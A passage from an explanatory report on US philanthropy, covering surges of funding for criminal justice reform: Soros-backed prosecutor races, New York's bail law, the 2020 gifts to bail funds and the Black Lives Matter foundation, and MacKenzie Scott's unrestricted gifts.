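The Florida Rights Restoration Coalition, which campaigned to give the vote back to people with felony convictions, grew fastest. Its director, Desmond Meade, had a conviction himself and began by working unpaid from his car. The coalition's first major grant was $48,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2016. Its budget was $1 million in 2017 and $7 million in 2018, when nearly 65 per cent of Florida's voters approved the change, according to *Making the Case* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2022). Legislators then required people to pay their fines and court fees first, which took the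 vote away from an estimated 774,000 of the 1.4 million who had regained it. In 2020 donors rushed to pay those debts before the election, and the budget reached $53 million.

Most organisations could not absorb a fifty-threefold rise in funding over three years. Meade's could, much as GiveDirectly could absorb its own surge, because it was passing much of the money on. Meade thinks the money would have achieved more if it had come earlier, when he needed organisers.

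### Soros and the prosecutors

Charities can't pay for election campaigns, so Soros supported candidates through super PACs, chiefly the Justice & Public Safety PAC and its state offshoots. Americans elect more than 2,300 local prosecutors, usually called district attorneys, in contests that used to attract little money and often had only one candidate. Whitney Tymas, who ran the PAC, told UALR Public Radio (2022) that only real money could change an office whose holders were overwhelmingly white men.

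In 2016 the PAC's Florida branch spent $1.4 million on television in the last weeks of Aramis Ayala's successful campaign in Orlando, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2017). The next year Soros spent almost $1.7 million to help the civil rights lawyer Larry Krasner win Philadelphia's Democratic primary. In 2022 the PAC spent $384,000 on a primary in Cumberland County, Maine, five times what the two candidates had raised together. Jacqueline Sartoris, the candidate it supported, had no say in its advertisements and ran one of her own to distance herself from them. She still wonders whether she owes her win to the voters or to Soros.

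Davis Vanguard's *Soros-Backed PAC Spending Reshapes District Attorney Races Nationwide* (2025), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that the PAC's side won 77 per cent of more than 60 races in a decade. The win rate doesn't show how much the money mattered, because the PAC could pick races that looked winnable.

The Law Enforcement Legal Defense Fund, which defends police officers, estimates that Soros spent more than $40 million supporting 75 prosecutors, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Soros Prosecutors Run Half of America's Largest Jurisdictions*. That total is generous. For example, the Free Beacon reports that Soros gave more than $1 million to Manhattan's Alvin Bragg, but Sherman (2023) found in *Trump’s attacks on Manhattan DA Alvin Bragg’s backing by George Soros* that Soros gave $1 million to the political committee of Color of Change, a racial justice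 group, in the month it endorsed Bragg. Even at $40 million, Soros's election money was less than 2 per cent of the roughly $2.1 billion in Wolfe's table for 2015 to 2021.

### What reformers won

Congress passed the First Step Act in December 2018. It shortened some federal sentences and let many prisoners earn earlier release. The philanthropies of Soros and the conservative Koch brothers backed it, as did the ACLU, the American Conservative Union and Jared Kushner, President Trump's son-in-law, whose father had served time in a federal prison. The Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank, later estimated that people released under the Act reoffended about 37 per cent less than similar people released before it.

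States and localities hold the vast majority of American prisoners, and by early 2020 they had passed more than 200 laws meant to reduce incarceration. Louisiana and Oklahoma, which had the highest incarceration rates in the country, both passed such laws. Oklahoma's reform coalition included both the ACLU and Right on Crime, a conservative group.

The jail programme had mixed results. Philadelphia cut its jail population by 36 per cent and Cook County, which contains Chicago, by 26 per cent, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Safety and Justice Challenge Expands to 52 Cities, Counties*. But after the foundation had spent $117 million, its own evaluation found that other places were struggling and that jail populations had grown in some of them. Where numbers fell, it was mainly because fewer people were entering jail, according to MacArthur Foundation's *$18 Million in Grants to Rethink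 Local Justice Systems*. Changes in length of stay contributed little, and racial gaps persisted.

The national prison population fell from about 1.56 million in 2014 to 1.43 million in 2019, while the jail population barely changed. The large drop came in 2020, and donors can't take much credit for it, because the pandemic closed courts and jails released people to limit infection. Some of that drop has since reversed.

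### New York's bail law

In New York, a reform of the rules on bail and trials passed and then lost ground. Supporters often told the story of Kalief Browder, a teenager accused of stealing a backpack. He spent three years in the Rikers Island jail without a trial because his family couldn't pay bail, and he killed himself in 2015. JustLeadershipUSA, an organisation led by former prisoners, campaigned statewide for the reform. Open Philanthropy was one of its funders, as Fox News noted in a critical article. FWD.us, the advocacy group that Zuckerberg helped start, also campaigned for the reform.

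The grants paid for organising, but the Democrats' winning control of the New York State Senate in November 2018 was decisive. The following April they passed the law as part of the budget. From 1 January 2020 judges could no longer set money bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and had to release the defendants, under supervision if necessary. Unlike judges in almost every other state, New York judges also may not consider a defendant's danger to the public when they set bail.

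Support collapsed within weeks. In polls by Siena College, 55 per cent of the state's voters had thought the change would be good for New York in April 2019, but only 33 per cent thought so by February 2020. Newspapers covered defendants who were released and promptly arrested again. The police commissioner blamed the law for a jump in serious crime in the first two months of the year, which was far too short a period to tell. Democrats amended the law three times:

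- In April 2020 they lengthened the list of charges for which a judge could set bail.
- In April 2022, with a new mayor, Eric Adams, pressing for tougher rules, they added more cases involving repeat offences.
- In May 2023, after the Republican Lee Zeldin had come within about six points of winning the governorship on a platform of fighting crime, they removed a requirement that judges choose the least restrictive condition that would bring a defendant back to court.

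René Ropac and Michael Rempel, of the Data Collaborative for Justice at John Jay College, published the main evaluation in March 2023. They matched people in New York City who were released under the law with similar people for whom judges had set bail, and followed both groups for two years. Police rearrested 44 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second. The evaluation found no clear effect for charges where judges could still set bail but did so less often. Among people with substantial recent criminal histories, the reform increased rearrests. The six-point gap is less certain than it looks, because matching can't account for everything a judge sees in court and the pandemic disrupted both arrests and trials.

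The criminologists Sishi Wu and David McDowall found that murder, larceny and car theft rose across New York State after the law took effect. But when they compared the state with a weighted mix of other states that had no such reform, they could attribute only a negligible part of the increase to the law.

Together, the two studies suggest that the law was right for most of the people it released but wrong for a minority with recent records. The first two amendments roughly targeted that minority, but legislators passed them before anyone had the evidence.

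New Jersey had nearly abolished money bail in 2017 without a comparable retreat. Philanthropic money had helped there too. New Jersey's judges use a risk-scoring tool that Arnold Ventures and its partners spent more than $50 million developing and promoting. The pretrial jail population fell by more than 40 per cent in three years. Jaclyn Jahn and Jessica Simes later compared New Jersey with other states and found no increase in gun violence. Unlike New York's law, New Jersey's had a Republican champion, Governor Chris Christie, and it let judges hold dangerous defendants after a hearing, so opponents had fewer alarming releases to point to.

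### The defeats in California

Chesa Boudin, a former public defender, narrowly won San Francisco's race for district attorney in 2019. Voters recalled him in June 2022, by 55 per cent to 45. His opponents raised about $7 million, more than twice what his supporters raised, and much of it came through a committee funded by wealthy local investors.

In Los Angeles County, George Gascón unseated the district attorney in 2020 with the help of more than $2 million from Soros. On his first day he ordered his office to stop seeking most of the state's sentencing enhancements, which lengthen prison terms, and his prosecutors' union sued him. Two attempts to recall him failed to collect enough signatures. Most of the large donors of 2020 stayed out of the 2024 race, and Nathan Hochman, a former federal prosecutor, beat him that November by about 20 points.

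In 2011 several grantmakers set up a group called Californians for Safety and Justice. Its political arm led the campaign for Proposition 47, which in 2014 made drug possession and thefts of up to $950 misdemeanours. In November 2024 about 68 per cent of California voters backed Proposition 36, which undid part of that reform. It let prosecutors charge repeat thieves with felonies again and created a felony for repeated possession of hard drugs, which a defendant can clear by completing treatment. Walmart, Target and Home Depot were among the main funders of Proposition 36.

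Some evidence supported the retailers. The Public Policy Institute of California estimated in 2018 that Proposition 47 had raised thefts by about 9 per cent, though it found no effect on violent crime. Other researchers found that the theft result depended on which states they compared California with.

### Does declining to prosecute raise crime?

The best study of individual defendants, by Amanda Agan, Jennifer Doleac and Anna Harvey, covers Boston and its surrounding county. The court there assigned minor cases more or less at random to prosecutors, some of whom dropped many more cases than others, so defendants assigned to lenient prosecutors were much like those assigned to strict ones. Among defendants whose outcome depended on which prosecutor they were assigned, having the case dropped more than halved the chance of a new criminal complaint within two years. First-time defendants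 benefited most.

This finding covers borderline cases of non-violent misdemeanours and can't be generalised to serious crime or to people with long records. The study also found similar benefits, and no apparent rise in local crime, after Rachael Rollins, elected in 2018, announced a presumption against prosecuting fifteen minor offences.

Announcing a more lenient policy might encourage offenders even if prosecuting any one of them does no good, so crime rates across whole jurisdictions also matter. Agan, Doleac and Harvey compared several dozen places that had elected reform prosecutors with others that had not, and found no significant effect on crime. Nick Petersen, Ojmarrh Mitchell and Shi Yan studied the hundred largest counties from 2000 to 2020, and found that property crime was about 7 per cent higher under reform prosecutors, with no difference in violent crime.

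Thomas Hogan, a former prosecutor, attributed about 74 extra homicides a year in Philadelphia between 2015 and 2019 to a policy of prosecuting less. Other researchers reanalysed his data and found that the result disappeared when they made other reasonable choices in the analysis. District Attorney Larry Krasner took office in 2018, so his policies could not explain any extra homicides before then.

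A modest rise in property crime therefore looks possible, and a large effect on violence looks unlikely. That wouldn't have reassured shopkeepers in San Francisco, where theft was the crime voters could see.

### Was it the money, or the murders?

Homicides in the United States rose by nearly 30 per cent in 2020, the largest one-year increase on record. They rose in every region, under both traditional and reform prosecutors. The Law Enforcement Legal Defense Fund's *Justice For Sale* (2022) objects that crime was already rising before 2020 in most places with reform prosecutors, but it doesn't compare those places, which are mostly large cities, with similar cities that had kept traditional prosecutors. The Daily Caller News Foundation has the same problem when it reports that crime rose faster than the national average in most places with MacArthur's jail grants.

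A 2024 study by Terry-Ann Craigie and Ames Grawert of the Brennan Center, which supports bail reform, followed 33 cities from 2015 to 2021, 22 of which had changed their bail rules. It found no significant relationship between the reforms and crime.

Reformers were blamed for a national crime wave, which explains most of the reaction in 2021 and 2022. In October 2022 a record 56 per cent of Americans told Gallup that crime was up in their area. But two of the biggest reversals happened outside the crime wave. New York's legislators first cut back the bail law in April 2020, before shootings surged that summer, when voters were reacting to news about particular defendants. In California, Gascón lost and Proposition 36 passed in late 2024, when homicides had been falling for about two years. Shoplifting and open drug use probably mattered more to voters there than murder.

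Soros's spending does not appear to have been the main cause of the reaction against reform prosecutors, because those he helped most did not fare worst. Krasner was one of the first he backed heavily. Retired police officers formed a political committee largely to remove Krasner, and by November 2020 it had supported 69 candidates in 17 states, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020). Philadelphia recorded 562 homicides in 2021, the most in its history, and the Republican-led state House impeached him a year later. He nevertheless won re-election in 2021 and again in 2025, by which time homicides had fallen by more than half. Boudin lost his job although Soros had not spent heavily on him.

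The money did shape the reaction in other ways. It let opponents tie dozens of unrelated local officials to one rich, famous, foreign-born donor, and "Soros prosecutor" became a standard label in conservative media, sometimes with antisemitic overtones. It also put some candidates in office whose views were ahead of local opinion. A candidate who wins through outside advertising has fewer local supporters to defend her when something goes wrong, which is roughly what Sartoris feared.

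Funders were also more willing to pay for winning reforms than for defending them. Carmen Rojas, who runs the Marguerite Casey Foundation, told Jackson and colleagues that progressive donors too often count a victory and then don't fight to keep it. New York fits her complaint fairly well. So does Florida, where the legislature took the vote back from more than half of the people who had just regained it, although donors did help pay those people's court debts a year later.

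### The funders leave

Open Philanthropy announced in November 2021 that its criminal justice reform programme would become an independent organisation, Just Impact, run by the same team under Chloe Cockburn. It gave Just Impact about $50 million over three and a half years, or roughly $14 million a year, down from an average of about $22 million.

Robinson and Berger (2021) explained the decision in *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization*. By 2019, Open Philanthropy had concluded that it could do more good per dollar through the global health charities that GiveWell recommends, such as those distributing bednets, than through most programmes that help people in rich countries. Robinson and Berger praised the criminal justice team's work and said it had attracted other major donors.

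The argument is consistent with Open Philanthropy's stated aim, and the backlash had little to do with it, since the internal discussion had started more than a year earlier. It was still awkward for grantees, whose main evidence of success was the laws they had changed and the allies they had elected. No amount of such success would have brought the cost of helping an American prisoner near the cost of a bednet, so the field could lose its funder without having failed.

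The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (2021) had gone first. In January 2021 it promised $350 million over five years to a new organisation, the Just Trust, and $100 million over three years to FWD.us, while turning its own attention to science and education. MacArthur started talking to grantees in 2021 about ending its funding, announced the decision publicly in September 2022 and set 2025 as the final year. It gave grantees closing grants and training, and helped them look for other donors.

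Alex Busansky, who runs the nonprofit Impact Justice, blames technology donors who expected quick returns, as venture investors do, and left when none came. His explanation is probably true of some donors who arrived in 2020, when strangers also gave large sums to bail funds. It doesn't fit Open Philanthropy well, and MacArthur, which isn't a technology donor, had always planned to fund the work for a limited time.

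At first the successors kept making grants. The Just Trust granted more than $83 million in its first eighteen months, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Over $83 Million Out the Door in Eighteen Months*. InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that tracks liberal donors, reports that Just Impact has advised on more than $250 million of grants, five times its seed money. It also cites an October 2024 headline by Wolfe, according to which one network of criminal justice funders had moved $500 million in the previous year. If that is right, giving in 2023 may have been closer to the 2020 peak than the Candid figures suggest.

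At a discussion held by the Urban Justice Center (2023), New York campaigners said some smaller organisations had lost critical parts of their work to funding cuts, and asked for multi-year grants. The John Howard Association, a smaller group that monitors Illinois prisons, had known since 2022 that its MacArthur grant would be the last, but its director still expected a serious loss.

### The field in 2026

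The more severe drop in funding came in 2025. MacArthur's programme reached its planned end, and Just Impact's seed grant ran out at about the same time. Chan Zuckerberg's five-year commitment was also nearly over, and the organisation has since wound down all its funding for social advocacy. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) reported in November that Ford was ending a $2 billion programme of long-term, flexible grants to social justice groups. Each funder had given notice or at least kept its promises, but no one had staggered the end dates.

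In April 2025 the Justice Department cancelled roughly $500 million in grants to more than 200 organisations and state and tribal governments, according to Pareene (2026), in *The Federal Government Pulled Back $500 Million from Public Safety Organizations*. Pareene works for the Vera Institute of Justice, a research and reform group that lost $5 million in the cuts and sued to get it back. The Marshall Project (2025) found that police departments and courts lost money as well as reformers.

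Donations to Equal Justice USA, which worked on preventing violence, surged during the protests of 2020 and later plunged. Williams reports in *Is Trump Winning His War Against Civil Rights Nonprofits?* that its director, Jamila Hodge, had expected donors to stand by the group after Trump returned to office, but they pulled back for fear of attracting his attention. Federal cuts then cost the group about $3 million, and it closed. Its board chair, Leonard Noisette, had earlier directed Open Society's grants for criminal justice reform.

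Arnold Ventures is the main large funder still expanding its research. In the last quarter of 2025 it awarded more than $9 million for studies of which policies reduce crime and reoffending, according to its *Grants Announcement* (2026). Doleac, one of the researchers on the Boston study, has led Arnold Ventures' criminal justice work since 2023. MacArthur is paying for an archive of data from its jail programme, which more than 60 cities and counties eventually joined. Sinclair, in *Defining the Legacy and Ongoing Impact of the Safety and Justice Challenge*, expects the archive to open in early 2027.

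The reforms have survived better than their funding. The First Step Act remains law, and New York still bars money bail for most minor charges. Illinois abolished cash bail in 2023, and researchers at Loyola University Chicago found that jail populations fell and crime did not rise in the first year. In August 2025 Trump ordered his administration to identify places with cashless bail so that it could withhold federal money from them.

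Opponents are still campaigning against the prosecutors. Steve Descano, the chief prosecutor in Fairfax County, Virginia, faced a third recall effort in August 2026 (Crozier, 2026, *Virginia Soros prosecutor faces recall effort from anti-woke group*). The next month, a Texas House committee scheduled a hearing on the outside groups and spending behind the state's prosecutors (WBAP, 2026, *Soros-Backed Texas Prosecutors In Focus Ahead Of House Oversight Hearing*).

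Soros's network, which his son now runs, is also still funding progressive prosecutor campaigns. Roberts and Schmad (2026) found in *Soros network rebuilds progressive prosecutor push after string of election losses* that it had moved $1.7 million into the prosecutor PAC for the 2026 elections. In 2017 Soros spent about that much on Krasner's primary alone.

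## The 2020 donations to bail funds and Black Lives Matter groups

On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and protests spread across the United States within days. Many people sent money, usually in small amounts and often to groups they had not heard of a week earlier. Most of these donors asked what a group planned to do only after giving, unlike the foundations and rich donors behind the earlier surges.

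### A bail fund with one employee

When police in Minnesota arrest someone, a judge may demand a sum of money, called cash bail, before letting the person go home to await trial. The court normally returns the money if the defendant attends every hearing and keeps it otherwise. A bail fund pays for people who can't, then uses the returned money for someone else.

Simon Cecil, a graduate student, founded the Minnesota Freedom Fund in 2016, and at first it paid bails of up to $1,000. It took in $231,424 in 2019 and spent $99,863, according to tax data in ProPublica's *Minnesota Freedom Fund Inc*. Combs (2023) reported that it had one paid employee and seven or eight working board members when George Floyd died. Gifts that week reached $5 million and crashed the fund's donation page and email server. On 3 June, nine days after the murder, Nonprofit Quarterly (2020) put the total at $30 million.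 The fund's income for the year was $41.7 million, 180 times its 2019 income. It came from nearly a million gifts, so the average was a little over $40.

### Why bail could not use the money quickly

Most of the donors wanted to free protesters, but courts released many protesters without requiring bail. When the Minnesota Freedom Fund announced that it had spent just over $200,000, people on social media demanded to know what had happened to the rest, according to MinnPost's *Racial justice groups with sudden influx of money face new scrutiny* (2020). Fox 9's *Minnesota Freedom Fund promises transparency with $30 million in donations* reported Cecil's reply that the fund had paid every protest bail in the Twin Cities brought to its attention. He put the total at about $250,000, which was less than 1 per cent of the donations.

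The fund also helped ordinary defendants, but a bail fund uses up its money far more slowly than a charity that buys food or bednets. Suppose it puts $30 million into bails of $9,500, the Minnesota fund's average in 2021. If each case lasts a year, it can free about 3,150 people in the first year. If courts keep 10 per cent of the money, it loses $3 million that year, and after five years of reusing what comes back it still has nearly $18 million. The one-year cases and the 10 per cent are invented, but any plausible figures give a similar result. Because most of the money comes back, bail is also a good use of a small gift, which can free one person after another.

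The Minnesota Freedom Fund's *Statement on Why MFF Keeps Money in Its Accounts* (2023) gave more practical reasons. For each client, a staff member had to withdraw the exact sum in cash, take it to the jail and arrange the release with jail staff. Immigration bonds, which free people from immigration detention, took longer. Emptying the jail in 2020 would have used nearly all the money. Without a change in the law, the jail would have filled up again within months, while the courts could take years to return the cash.

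Even so, the fund posted $10 million in bail for 610 people and $2 million in bonds for 210 more in its first year, according to its tax return, as quoted in *Freedom isn’t free* by American Experiment, a conservative Minnesota think tank. Those sums are larger than the fund's total expenses for 2020, presumably because it counted bail as an expense only when it lost the money.

| Minnesota Freedom Fund, $ million | Income | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
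|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2020 | 41.7 | 7.3 | 34.6 |
| 2021 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 27.8 |
| 2022 | 0.3 | 7.0 | 21.6 |
| 2023 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
| 2024 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 15.0 |

The 2020 donors did not return, and contributions fell to about $287,000 in 2022 and $159,000 in 2024, which was less than the fund had raised in 2019. Most charities would have faced a severe funding shortfall, but the fund avoided one because it had kept so much of the 2020 money. That is the best defence of its slow spending, which donors had complained about.

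### Individual releases

The fund responded to the early complaints by loosening its rules. Jared Mollenkof, a public defender on its board, said that by July 2020 it had removed its limit on bail for people arrested in the unrest and raised the limit for everyone else. Greg Lewin, then its interim director, admitted that he often didn't look at the alleged crime.

The fund then paid $350,000 to free Christopher Boswell, who had two rape convictions and faced new charges of sexual assault and kidnapping, according to News From The States' *Minnesota Freedom Fund launches new arm to lobby for ending cash bail*. It also paid $2,000 to free Shawn Michael Tillman, whom prosecutors charged with murder three weeks later. Two people committed murder after the fund bailed them out on earlier, low-level charges, according to MPR News' *Minnesota Freedom Fund switches focus from cash bail to policy*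 (2025). The fund did not pay bail in either murder case.

The surge clearly contributed to Boswell's release, because a fund with $283,000 in the bank could not have paid a $350,000 bail. Tillman's case is different, since many small bail funds could have paid $2,000. The two are also a tiny share of the 2,978 people the Minnesota Freedom Fund says it has freed, though nobody has published a full count of later offences by those people.

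Two new directors took over in early 2021 and began reviewing each request, including the charges. They set up a team to help people with housing and treatment after release. They also capped the bail the fund would pay, and kept the cap secret so that judges wouldn't set bail just above it. But a strict cap might have kept Jaleel Stallings in jail until his trial. The fund had paid $75,000 for his release in 2020. Police and prosecutors portrayed him as a would-be killer of police officers, but a jury later acquitted him of eight charges.

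By then the fund was a national political target. Minnesota Republicans proposed a law to stop nonprofits from running bail funds, and in 2024 Donald Trump's allies attacked Kamala Harris for a 2020 tweet supporting the fund. The two directors left in 2023. Counting the leaders before and after them, five people ran the fund in five years.

Around the beginning of 2023, the fund set up a 501(c)(4) arm to lobby against cash bail. The 2020 gifts were of limited use for this because donors had given them to a charity. Under the IRS's sliding scale, a charity that spends $4 million a year may spend about $350,000 of that on lobbying. In May 2025, the fund stopped paying pretrial bail and said it would put its money into education and advocacy. Its spokesperson, Noble Frank, told MPR News that whenever the fund freed someone, another person was soon in the same cell. Frank also said that forfeited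 bail was a large part of the fund's costs and that the decision was not political.

### The Black Lives Matter Global Network Foundation

Black Lives Matter began in 2013 as a slogan, and many separate groups use the name. Its founders promised a decentralised organisation that local chapters would run by consensus. In 2020, however, most of the public's donations went to one body, the Black Lives Matter Global Network Foundation (Morrison and Tucker, 2025, *Justice Department investigating fraud allegations against Black Lives Matter leaders*, Associated Press).

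The Black Lives Matter foundation was hardly ready to handle money. It reported no income on its tax filing for the year to June 2020 because until then it had relied on a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives tax-deductible gifts for another group and keeps its accounts. Its income the next year was $79.6 million, according to ProPublica's *Black Lives Matter Foundation Inc*. The foundation has put its donations after George Floyd's murder at more than $90 million, probably counting over a different period.

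| Year to June | Income, $ million | Expenses, $ million | Net assets, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 79.6 | 37.7 | 41.9 |
| 2022 | 8.5 | 17.0 | 30.2 |
| 2023 | 4.7 | 10.8 | 25.9 |
| 2024 | 6.8 | 9.1 | 23.5 |

Patrisse Cullors, one of the movement's three founders, ran the foundation without a salary. In the year most of the money arrived, she was its only voting director and held no board meetings. She left in May 2021, and the two people the foundation named to succeed her never took up the job.

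The foundation hardly hired at all, unlike the organisations in Allardice's account of growth, which hire too fast. Wages came to about $200,000 in the year to June 2021, 0.5 per cent of its spending, and consultants did much of the work. The largest payment to a consultant, $2.1 million, went to a firm owned by Shalomyah Bowers, who became the board's secretary, according to The Black Wall Street Times' *Fraud lawsuit against Black Lives Matter foundation dismissed in California* (2023). The foundation also paid a security company run by Cullors's brother, who later joined its staff as head of security. All four of its tax returns from 2021 to 2024 report business with insiders. Such deals can be legal and fairly priced, but the board could not check them because it never met.

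The foundation put $32 million into stocks as the start of an endowment, which was a sensible way to treat a windfall. A board member put its operating budget at about $4 million a year, according to the Associated Press story in The Independent. The foundation got into far more trouble over a property near Los Angeles, with a six-bedroom house, that it bought for about $6 million in October 2020. It did not announce the purchase, and the public learned of it from *New York* magazine in April 2022. Its leaders said the house was meant for Black artists, and Cullors acknowledged holding two private parties there. A charity can reasonably own a building, but the foundation had hidden the purchase from donors who were already asking where their money had gone.

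Ten local chapters had complained publicly in November 2020 that most chapters had received little or no money from the foundation and that it had made Cullors executive director without consulting them. The foundation announced grants to chapters and other groups a few months later. In September 2022 a coalition of chapters called Black Lives Matter Grassroots, led by Melina Abdullah, sued the foundation and Bowers, alleging that he had siphoned off millions in fees. The foundation's lawyers, Foley & Lardner, moved to strike the suit under a California law that protects free speech, according to their *Foley Wins Dismissal of Lawsuit Against Black Lives Matter Global Network Foundation* (2023). In June 2023 the judge dismissed the case before trial, finding the specific allegations against Bowers "confusing and unintelligible". She later ordered the chapters' group to pay more than $200,000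 of the foundation's legal costs, according to Audacy's *Black Lives Matter Foundation wins more than $200K in attorneys' fees, costs*.

In 2024 the Black Lives Matter Global Network Foundation sued its sponsor, the Tides Foundation, which had agreed in 2020 to receive donations for it, over more than $33 million. A judge dismissed the suit with prejudice in March 2026, so it can't be filed again, and Bloomberg Law's *BLM Nonprofit Drops Fraud Lawsuit Against Tides Foundation* (2026) reports a confidential settlement. In its *BLMGNF Public Statement*, the Black Lives Matter foundation retracted every allegation and acknowledged that Tides had done nothing wrong.

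Government investigators have not proved any wrongdoing by the foundation. Most of the state inquiries ended without official action, and Indiana dropped a lawsuit after the foundation supplied the documents the state wanted. In October 2025 Morrison and Tucker reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether Black Lives Matter leaders had defrauded donors, and had issued subpoenas and served at least one search warrant. One of their sources said the inquiry had begun under President Biden. The foundation's leaders received subpoenas, but the foundation said it was not a target. No charge against it has since become public.

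These troubles probably hurt the foundation's fundraising, though its income would have dropped anyway once the protests ended. They are a poor explanation for the movement's loss of public support. The Pew Research Center found that 67 per cent of American adults supported Black Lives Matter in June 2020 and 55 per cent in September. In September, few people knew anything about the foundation's accounts, and the house had not yet been sold.

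### Pledges and payments

Large companies also promised far larger sums for racial equity in 2020. *The Washington Post* found that the 50 largest public companies in the United States and their foundations had committed at least $49.5 billion by August 2021. Of that, $45.2 billion was loans and investments from which they could profit, more than half of it mortgages, and $4.2 billion was grants. Thirty-seven companies confirmed paying a total of at least $1.7 billion.

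Many of the pledges ran for several years and some companies would not disclose what they had paid, so the gap between promises and payments is weaker evidence of broken promises than it appears. For movements, the purpose of the grants matters more than that gap. About $70 million went to groups working specifically on criminal justice reform. Three small Minnesota organisations, the Minnesota Freedom Fund, Black Visions Collective and Reclaim the Block, together raised nearly as much from the public in 2020. Private foundations' promises are harder to check because Candid's totals count commitments rather than payments.

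### Ceilings, regrants and sponsors

The Minnesota Freedom Fund paused donations, but people kept giving, according to Complex's *Minnesota Freedom Fund Addresses Backlash for Using $200K to Bail Out Protesters*. A declared ceiling would have needed a figure, a closed payment page and the name of somewhere else to give. The fund had about $12 million in bail and bonds to post in 2020, so a ceiling of $15 million would have covered that year's work comfortably. At the end of 2024 it still held another $15 million. But nobody could have worked out that figure in the first week of June 2020, when the payment page was crashing and the fund didn't know how many protesters the police would arrest.

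Passing money on was more realistic, and several bail funds did so. The Minnesota Freedom Fund regranted $6.2 million, about 15 per cent of what it received in 2020. But regranting can move the problem to smaller groups. Black Visions Collective and Reclaim the Block, which wanted to defund the Minneapolis police, together raised $26.1 million, and one of their staff went from writing about 15 cheques a week to 200. Young Black organisers complained in an open letter that the two groups were hard to reach while protesters needed goggles and medical care. The groups then set aside $1 million for emergencies and set a date to announce how they would distribute more.

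The worst outcome of regranting may have been in Oklahoma City. Black Lives Matter OKC, a local group separate from the national foundation, received $4.7 million from the Community Justice Exchange, a national bail fund organisation, $300,000 from the Massachusetts Bail Fund and $350,000 from Minnesota. The group had a fiscal sponsor, the Alliance for Global Justice, which charged 8 per cent. The Frontier, an Oklahoma news site, reported that because the group had no bank account, the sponsor sent $3.5 million to the personal account of the group's director, T. Sheri Dickerson, in July 2020. Dickerson moved $2.9 million of it to a new account for the group and posted about $4.5 million in bail in all, according to an indictment summarised by NonDoc.

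In December 2025 a federal grand jury charged Dickerson with 20 counts of wire fraud and five of money laundering. The main allegation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Executive Director of Black Lives Matter OKC Charged with Wire Fraud*, is that Dickerson put at least $3.15 million of returned bail into personal accounts and spent it on houses, travel and shopping. Dickerson has called the charges politically motivated. The trial was scheduled for December 2026, and Dickerson is presumed innocent unless convicted. In a separate case in October 2024, a court sentenced Sir Maejor Page, who ran Black Lives Matter of Greater Atlanta, to 42 months in prison for fraud and money laundering.

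In October 2020, five Oklahoma protesters whose cases had just ended, including the journalist Tyreke Baker, said at a press conference that the group had misspent donations. Baker says nobody believed them. In April 2022 the Minnesota fund gave up its right to reclaim its $350,000 and let the Oklahoma group keep the money for future bails. This was generous, but it removed the only occasion when someone outside the group would have had to see the money.

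If the charges are true, having a sponsor was not enough to prevent misuse, since this one accepted annual reports certifying that the money had gone to proper purposes. According to court records, Dickerson paid some of the bail in her own name, so the court clerks made out the refunds to her. The national funds could have withheld grants until the group had a bank account and agreed to post all bail through it. That might have delayed some releases by a few days in July 2020, when judges were setting bail in six figures and people were being held in one of the deadliest jails in the country.

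## MacKenzie Scott's large gifts to nonprofits

MacKenzie Scott, a novelist, received a large holding of Amazon shares in her 2019 divorce from Jeff Bezos and promised to give away most of her wealth. In December 2025 she disclosed another $7.1 billion of gifts, bringing her total since 2019 to $26.3 billion, according to Fortune (2025). *After $26 billion in gifts, MacKenzie Scott is still worth $27 billion* (Lin, 2026) still put the total at about $26 billion in late November 2026. That probably leaves out most of what she gave in 2026, since she tends to announce gifts in batches.

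Most of Scott's gifts come as a surprise. Her staff quietly research a group, then someone phones its leader to say the money is coming. She pays the whole sum at once, and the group may spend it on anything, at any time, with little or no reporting. Her website lists about 2,700 gifts.

Scott's gifts are the closest thing to a systematic test of whether sudden money harms organisations. They mostly arrived at times unrelated to what the recipients were doing, and enough groups received them to allow statistical comparisons. It is hard to isolate the effect of money in the other cases, because the bail funds received theirs after a murder put them in the news, and the marriage funders' money came with a plan.

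### What the recipients reported

The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a nonprofit that studies and advises foundations, surveyed Scott's recipients three times. In the first survey, 277 of more than 700 groups replied, and nearly 90 per cent of those said the gift was the largest unrestricted donation they had ever received (Fortune (2022)). *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues (2025)) reports the third and last survey, which went to 1,894 groups in June 2024 and drew 813 replies (43 per cent).

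The median gift was $5 million, and the median recipient's annual budget was $7 million. As a share of each recipient's budget for the previous year, the median gift was 77 per cent. Slides from a webinar on the study, Orr Group's *Breaking the Mold* (2025), put the equivalent for a typical foundation grant at 7 per cent.

Recipients spent the money slowly. Those who got it in 2020 had spent a median of 60 per cent four years later, and those who got it in 2022 had spent 30 per cent. Only 15 per cent of all the groups had spent everything, and more than a third planned to make the gift last six years or longer. Among the uses they reported:

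- 61 per cent started new programmes
- 56 per cent built up reserves
- 37 per cent raised salaries
- 23 per cent paid into an endowment

About two-thirds of the groups hired people, but the median number hired was two. Only ten had failed to keep permanent jobs they created with the gift.

Many foundation staff had expected other donors to withdraw. Seven per cent of the recipients said a funder had told them it was stopping because of Scott's gift. Around 70 per cent believed they had lost no funders, and the rest thought they had lost one or weren't sure. Half said fundraising had become easier, and 13 per cent said it had become harder. The Center also surveyed 243 foundation leaders. Sixteen per cent said a Scott gift would make them less likely to support a group, while 53 per cent worried that funders might see recipients as no longer needing their money. The leaders may be overestimating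 other funders' reluctance to give or underestimating their own.

Seven per cent of recipients expected a lot of difficulty covering the continuing costs of what the gift had paid for, and another 21 per cent expected some. Small groups were no more worried than large ones. But 62 per cent of the foundation leaders named a funding cliff as one of the main drawbacks of Scott's method. The survey covered expectations and did not count cliffs that had already happened. Few could have happened by then, because even the 2020 recipients typically still had 40 per cent of the money.

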